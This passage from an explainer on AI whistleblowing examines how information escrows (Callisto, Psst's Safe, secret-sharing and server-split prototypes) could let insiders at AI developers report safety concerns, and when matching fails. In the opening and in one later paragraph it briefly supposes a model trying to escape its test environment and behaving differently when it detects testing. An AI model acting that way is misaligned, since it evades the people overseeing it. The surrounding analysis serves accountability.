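Evidence can also disappear before anyone asks for it. The NRC's advice to look for erasures doesn't help much with a database that the company's own administrators can edit. An order to preserve particular files can expose the source, as happened at Halliburton. A law could solve both problems by requiring developers to keep all safety test records for several years and to give a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each record as soon as the record is created. The regulator couldn't read the contents from the fingerprint, but could use it to check whether someone had later changed or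 deleted the record. The regulator still couldn't detect a test that the company never recorded.

Saved weights would let an investigator repeat the test, which would be especially useful if the company said the original test was faulty. The investigator would also need the same instructions, tools and safeguard settings, because a small change in any of them could change the result.

The hardest case would be a single insider who says that an unreleased model tried to escape its test environment, when nobody else saw it and the logs are gone. If the company kept the weights, an investigator could run the model again, but models don't behave in exactly the same way every time. If this one tries to escape in 1% of runs, the investigator has a 63% chance of seeing an attempt in 100 runs and a 95% chance in about 300. The model might also behave differently if it could tell that it was being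 tested. If the investigator saw no escape attempt, the report would remain unproven, but that wouldn't be a good reason to conclude that the insider lied.

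## Holding reports in escrow until others match them

Seven of the worried attendee's colleagues were in the same meeting, and an investigator would find two consistent accounts of it much harder to dismiss than one. But she doesn't know which of them share her concern, and asking them would reveal it.

An information escrow could help an insider find out whether anyone else has reported the same problem. It keeps each report sealed and releases it only under conditions set in advance. The usual condition is a matching threshold, the number of similar reports that must arrive before the escrow releases any of them. At a threshold of two, the insider's report stays sealed until a second person describes the same problem.

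With an escrow, nobody is supposed to read a report or act on it before there is a match. More familiar arrangements have some of the same functions, but they let someone see the information earlier. A drop box stores reports, but its owner can read each one as soon as it arrives. A lawyer may notice that two clients have the same complaint, but only after hearing both. The organizer of an open letter can wait for 50 signatures before publishing it, but sees every name as it comes in.

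### Why a sealed report may be easier to send

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) argues for using escrow to collect accusations. Its main example is sexual harassment at universities, but it also discusses whistleblowing. It gives two reasons why someone who would support another person's complaint may refuse to make the first one. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish. She may also be unsure whether what she experienced was wrong, and hearing that others object to the same behavior can settle the doubt. Both reasons apply to the attendee, who fears retaliation and can't rule out that the test was faulty.

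An escrow addresses an insider's fear of being the only one to report, because it forwards her report only together with someone else's. When she files it, she can't tell whether she is the first or is completing a match, so nobody has to report knowing that they are alone.

Sealed reports can also make better evidence. Once an accusation is public, later accusers may copy its details or reinterpret their own memories to fit. People who don't know about each other's reports can't do this, so an unusual detail that appears in two reports is strong evidence. A sealed report also records what someone remembered when they filed it, perhaps years before anyone investigates.

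Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who each harass between one and four students. Without an escrow, each victim had a 10% chance of complaining directly. When they added an escrow with a threshold of two, 5% of the direct complainants switched to it, and 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent used it. The chance that a harasser faced an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. For a professor with only one victim, it fell from 10% to 9.5%, because a victim who switched to the escrow could never be matched. About three-quarters of deposits never found a match. A threshold of three left 97% of deposits unmatched and made investigations slightly rarer than with no escrow.

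The simulation's inputs were guesses that Ayres and Unkovic collected informally from professors and students, so the exact results mean little. But the simulation does show that an escrow can do harm when it mostly diverts people who would have complained directly. When each victim had a 70% chance of complaining directly, adding the escrow lowered the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%.

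Escrows for other purposes have had mixed results. Nebraska once let opponents in lawsuits deposit secret settlement offers, which the escrow would reveal only if they were compatible. They deposited 252 offers, and one case settled. A dating escrow at Yale matched 856 couples in 2004 from 5,143 secret crushes.

### Objections and replies

Some people whose reports are never matched would have complained directly if they had not used the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic's main remedy is to let a depositor turn her sealed report into a direct complaint at any time. They suggest that writing the report may give her the resolve to do so, and that the escrow could remind her before a legal deadline passes. Waiting also carries a risk for insiders who hope for a financial award, because under the False Claims Act only the first person to bring a claim can pursue it, and a colleague could file while an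 insider's report is in escrow.

Escrow could also encourage liars, who would have the same safety in numbers. Someone might make a false deposit to find out whether anyone else had complained. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore send matched reports straight to the authorities, without first introducing the depositors to each other. They would also bar people from withdrawing a deposit for a year or two, so that anyone who was only testing the system could not quickly take back the accusation. These rules protect the accused, but an honest insider would also lose control of her report as soon as she deposited it.

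Investigators might get used to matched complaints and stop taking single ones seriously. Ayres and Unkovic reply that uncorroborated complaints already fare badly, so the change might be small, but they still warn authorities to guard against it. This could be a serious problem for AI safety, because some of the worst dangers may have only one witness.

The accused may also have to answer several carefully preserved accounts of events that he barely remembers. Ayres and Unkovic would let him deposit his own version in advance. A developer that decides to leave out a test result could similarly record its reasons at the time.

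### Eight people at one meeting

Suppose each of the eight people at the meeting decides independently whether to report, and each has a 5% chance of doing so alone. The chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If an escrow with a threshold of two raises each person's willingness to 25%, the chance of a match is the chance that neither zero nor one of them makes a deposit:

1 − 0.75⁸ − (8 × 0.25 × 0.75⁷) = 63%

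| How they report | Each person's willingness | Chance that a report gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 5% | 34% |
| Escrow with a threshold of two | 25% | 63% |
| Escrow with a threshold of three | 25% | 32% |
| Escrow with a threshold of two | 10% | 19% |

The escrow therefore has to make people much more willing to report just to equal direct reporting. Willingness must triple to about 15% at a threshold of two, and reach about 26% at a threshold of three.

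The table assumes that everyone uses the escrow, but some people would still report directly, so whether the escrow helps depends on who uses it as well as how many do. If all the direct reporters keep doing so, and another 5% of people make deposits instead of staying silent, the chance that something gets out rises from 34% to 38%. If half of the direct reporters also switch to the escrow, the chance falls to 28%.

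The eight people probably wouldn't decide independently either. Suppose the company frightens everyone into silence in half of cases, and in the other half each person has a 50% chance of depositing a report. Each person's overall chance of depositing is still 25%, but the chance of a match drops from 63% to 48%.

A match can make the company more likely to suspect the attendee. If the company suspects all eight attendees equally, the chance that she is a source is 12.5% when it knows that one of them talked and 25% when it knows that two did. But the company would find it harder to discredit two people than one. Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder, has noticed that whistleblowers who come forward as a group tend to fare better. She told TIME that when several former Microsoft employees disclosed the company's AI work for oil companies, Microsoft couldn't immediately tell who had supplied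 the information, so it couldn't go after one person.

### Callisto

Project Callisto, which used an escrow to help students report sexual assault, had reached 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, according to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018). A student could ask Callisto to hold her report until someone else accused the same person, so the threshold was always two. Students who had been assaulted were five times as likely to report it if they visited their university's Callisto site. The average time before they reported fell from 11 months to four.

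These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the effect came from matching. Students who look up a reporting site are probably already more inclined to report than others, and some may have just needed an easy place to do it. Matching would also be harder for an AI escrow than it was for Callisto, where students could name the same attacker, because two engineers may describe the same danger in different terms.

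Students also had to trust one organization to keep their reports sealed. Arun and colleagues point out that a powerful person might pressure such an organization or break into its systems, and that even suspecting this could deter people from reporting.

### An escrow that no single organization can open

Arun and colleagues use a method called Shamir secret sharing to split each secret among several independent organizations, so that only a majority of them can recover it. Suppose there are three organizations and the secret is the number 7. The attendee's computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and gives each organization one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). A line can be drawn from any one of these points to any possible secret on the axis, so an organization learns nothing about the secret from its own point. Any two organizations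 can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7. The real system uses much larger numbers.

The attendee would use the system like this:

1. She registers under her real name, preferably on joining the company, so that the timing reveals nothing. She receives a set of one-time keys, perhaps ten a year. No minority of the organizations can link a key to her.
2. When she has something to report, she connects through Tor and sends the encrypted report with one of her keys. She adds a label that says who is accused and of what, and she chooses her own threshold. Her computer splits the label and the key that decrypts the report among the organizations.
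3. The organizations jointly turn each label into a scrambled code. Identical labels produce identical codes, so the organizations can spot a match without reading either label.
4. Once there are enough matching reports to satisfy everyone in the group, a majority of the organizations decrypt them, look up the real names and send everything to an authority chosen in advance.

Suppose three people file matching reports with thresholds of two, three and five. The escrow releases nothing, because the person who chose five needs more reports, which leaves the person who chose three one short and the person who chose two alone. If a fourth person files with a threshold of three, the escrow releases the reports with thresholds of two, three and three, because a group of three meets all of those thresholds. The report with a threshold of five stays sealed until another matching report arrives with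 a threshold of five or less.

A company could try to exploit these personal thresholds by taking over one of the organizations and filing a fake report about itself with a threshold of 500. If the system compared the fake with all the other reports, the company would learn whether a real one existed without the fake ever being released. Arun and colleagues prevent this by comparing only reports that are waiting for the same number of further matches. The fake is waiting for 499 more, while a real report with a threshold of two is waiting for one. To find the real report, the company would also have to choose a threshold of two, and the match would then release the name of whoever filed the fake.

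Ayres and Unkovic considered personal thresholds but rejected them. They thought depositors might not understand why their reports stayed sealed after enough others had arrived, and that people would choose thresholds too high to produce many investigations. Arun and colleagues reply that someone who accuses an employer or a government may gain little from one or two supporters and could need 50 or even 500. Both arguments have some force, but if only eight people know about a problem, a report with a threshold of 50 will never be released.

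The system protects people only until a match, when the authority learns everyone's name. Someone must also vouch for identities at the start, and Arun and colleagues suggest that the employer could do this. An AI developer that enrolled all its staff would learn nothing about who later used the system, but a developer that disliked the idea could refuse. Arun and colleagues built a prototype and found it fast enough for normal use.

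### How Psst's Safe works now

Psst opened its Safe in January 2025, and GIJN reports that it loosely followed Callisto's model. It is much simpler than Arun and colleagues' system, and lawyers do the matching. To use it, the attendee would go through these steps:

1. She opens the Safe on a personal device with no work software, ideally in Tor Browser, and writes a detailed description of her concern. According to AIWI, the Safe doesn't accept document dumps.
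2. She chooses what happens to it. She can have a lawyer read it immediately, keep it sealed unless it matches another deposit, or store it as a private, dated record. Columbia Journalism Review reports that she can change her mind later.
3. If she wants to wait for a match, she confirms that she is seeking legal advice, which is meant to make the deposit privileged. She can tag it with the company, the department and the type of concern. Psst recommends leaving a Signal or encrypted email contact.
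4. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand.
5. If the tags match, a lawyer decrypts the deposits to check that they really concern the same problem, then contacts each depositor about her legal options. Psst promises that no depositor will learn who the others are or what they wrote unless they decide otherwise.

TIME reports that if both depositors agree, Psst can bring them together to discuss the problem and perhaps start a lawsuit. Requiring their consent gives them more control than Ayres and Unkovic's system would, because that system would automatically release their reports to the authorities.

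The seal depends on Psst's lawyers keeping their promise, because a lawyer holds the decryption key. TIME also notes that an adversary could sue to get the key. Psst's descriptions differ on when a lawyer uses it. Psst tells people logging in to the Safe that a lawyer decrypts matching deposits before contacting anyone, but tells them on its home page that they can choose decryption after a match. An insider who wants to make that choice herself can ask Psst which description is right. It is also unclear whether the lawyers' key could open a record she stored only for herself.

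The only public figures, which Gibson gave GIJN, cover Psst's first year. Psst received about 100 requests for support that year, including deposits in the Safe from 55 employees. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away, and few had used the matching feature when Gibson gave the figures. Gibson said the system had found at least one match but couldn't give details.

A new escrow normally produces few matches. Fifty-five deposits make 1,485 possible pairs, but most of them would involve different companies or different problems. Doubling the deposits would roughly quadruple the pairs. Psst might therefore find far more matches by concentrating on a few AI developers than by attracting the same number of people from across tech and government.

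The Safe is also meant for people who, like the three Meta whistleblowers, each know only part of a story. Gibson told GIJN that this is becoming more common as companies restrict information more tightly. One employee might know that a test gave an alarming result, and another that the safety report left something out. Neither account would be very useful alone, but the system has to match them, and the two employees might well choose different tags.

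### Splitting a report among servers

In 2025 the Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard built two prototypes that could remove the lawyers from the matching, alongside its tools for proving employment. The first is the Rendezvous Protocol. Trapp describes how it works:

1. The attendee's device encrypts her report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst or a journalist, can read it.
2. Her device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers that different organizations run. No server can read its fragment.
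3. She attaches a proof of employment and a label, such as "Company Y, fraud".
4. When enough reports with the same company and issue have arrived, each server sends its fragments to the recipient. The recipient sets the threshold.
5. If enough servers agree that there is a match, the recipient can reassemble the encrypted reports and decrypt them.

If any three of five servers can complete a report, one faulty server can't block a release by withholding its fragment, and one dishonest server can't cause an early release. Even if three servers conspired, they would recover only an encrypted report, because the recipient has the key. But the recipient could read it early by conspiring with those three servers, so the organizations that run the servers need to be independent of the recipient and each other.

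Unlike Arun and colleagues' system, Rendezvous doesn't require insiders to register under their real names or trust an authority with those names. But insiders can't choose their own thresholds, so someone who would come forward only with four others would have to stay away if the recipient had set the threshold at two.

The lab's second prototype compares reports inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer's processor, so the computer's owner can't see them. Before the attendee sends anything, her device can request cryptographic proof of which program is running there, a check called remote attestation. If someone at Psst had replaced the matching program with one that copied every report, the check would fail.

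The attendee would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have found flaws in some of these products. Trapp suggests using hardware from several manufacturers together with Rendezvous, so that one flaw wouldn't expose everything.

The Safe doesn't appear to use either prototype yet. Psst said in its Manifund appeal that it planned to release a version with automated pattern recognition in early 2025. Around the summer of 2026, it was advertising a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next Safe with secure hardware. Psst's *Safe* page lists encrypted pattern recognition as a feature of "upcoming versions". For now, an insider should assume that a lawyer will do the matching.

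A lawyer who opens two deposits and sees that they describe different problems can seal them again, whereas a program that compares only labels would release both.

### Where matching fails

An escrow that requires two or more matching reports will never release a report of a danger that only one person saw. An insider who was alone when a model tried to escape its test environment would therefore do better to ask a lawyer to read her report immediately. But people often can't tell whether anyone else noticed, so an insider who chooses to wait could set a date, such as three months later, to speak to a lawyer if there is still no match.

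Escrow is also a bad choice when the danger is urgent. Suppose the company plans to release the attendee's model in two weeks. If each of her seven colleagues has a 25% chance of making a deposit over the next year, with every day equally likely, the chance that at least one of them does so before the release is less than 7%.

Mismatched labels are a more ordinary cause of failure. The attendee might tag her deposit "AI safety", while a colleague angry about the same decision might choose "fraud" or "misleading the public". If each of the eight people has a 25% chance of being willing to file, and a match takes two deposits, the chance of a match is 63% when they all use the same label and 38% when they choose at random among three. Psst's lawyers might connect two deposits about the same department despite their different tags, but a system that requires identical labels would not.

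Broad labels would produce more matches but worse ones. If every concern at a company counted as "AI safety", a report about a biological weapons test might match one about long working hours for safety staff. Ayres and Unkovic discuss a similar problem with harassment complaints of very different severity. If the escrow releases a serious complaint along with a trivial one, the person who made the serious one has effectively come forward alone.

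A company could also plant a deposit. Suppose the attendee's employer tells a loyal employee to deposit a complaint about a missing test result. If Psst's lawyers find a match and contact him, the company learns that somebody else has complained, even if the lawyers tell him nothing about her. If both depositors then agree to meet, the company learns her name.

A threshold of three would help, because the company would need two planted deposits to expose one real one. Arun and colleagues' system would send the planted depositor's real name to the authority, which might deter a journalist or a prankster but probably not an employee following a manager's instructions. Psst lets depositors stay anonymous, so it has even less to deter such an employee. Its lawyers could instead contact some depositors at random, whether or not their reports matched. As with a regulator's random inspections, this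 would make it harder for the company to infer from the contact that there was a match. Psst would have to tell depositors about this in advance, because it would otherwise break its promise to leave them alone until a match.

Finally, two people may repeat the same rumor. Suppose neither of them attended the meeting, but both heard in the cafeteria that the company had hidden a dangerous result. They write their deposits separately, so the deposits appear to corroborate each other. If the rumor had a 50% chance of being true before the match, it still does afterwards. Psst's lawyers could catch this by asking each depositor what she saw herself and who told her the rest. The Safe could also require answers to these questions before accepting a deposit, which would be even more useful once software does the matching.

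### When several accusations are weak evidence

Accusations can be surprisingly weak evidence even when the accusers have never shared a rumor. The economists Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici explain why in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020). In their model, a potential offender decides how many people to harm. Each potential victim knows only whether he harmed them, and anyone who accuses him risks retaliation if the court doesn't convict. Some also have private reasons to accuse an innocent person or protect a guilty one.

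Suppose the punishment is severe, and the court convicts if it is confident enough that he committed at least one offense. In practice, two people have to accuse him before it is confident enough. The model then leads to a bad result:

1. The offender usually harms only one person, because harming a second would make the two accusations much more likely.
2. His victim can work this out. She expects that nobody else has a true accusation to make, so she would probably face retaliation alone.
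3. Someone he didn't harm has less reason to expect to be alone, because there may be a real victim who will accuse him.
4. Real victims therefore hold back more than they otherwise would, until they are hardly more likely to accuse him than anyone else is. The accusations then tell the court very little.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a person who saw wrongdoing reports it 25% of the time, and a person who saw none makes a mistaken or false report 5% of the time. If two people were in a position to see the same event, they are 25 times as likely to both report it if it happened as if it didn't (0.25² ÷ 0.05²). If they instead describe separate events, and a guilty company would have done only one of them, one report must be wrong. The two reports are then only five times as likely if the company is guilty as if it is innocent (0.25 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05²). If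 fear of being the only one to report lowers the real witness's rate to 6%, this ratio falls to 1.2.

If a company had a 20% chance of being guilty before anyone reported it, two reports would raise that chance to 86% in the first case, 56% in the second and 23% in the third.

Pei and Strulovici find that accusations become much more informative when the court judges each one separately. They also find that a lighter punishment can sometimes deter more offenses by making witnesses' reports more credible.

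An escrow removes some of the fear in their model, because a lone report stays sealed. But it can give a company the same incentive as the offender in their model. A developer that knew the escrow required two matching reports could divide its work so that only one employee saw each dangerous result. Each employee's report would then probably stay sealed for lack of a match.

The attendee's case is much stronger, because all eight people at the meeting saw the same decision. If she is right about what happened, the other seven know it too, and a second deposit from one of them would be good evidence. Two deposits about different tests on different models deserve more caution, even if both are labeled "AI safety". A lawyer who opens them should ask whether either would be convincing without the other.
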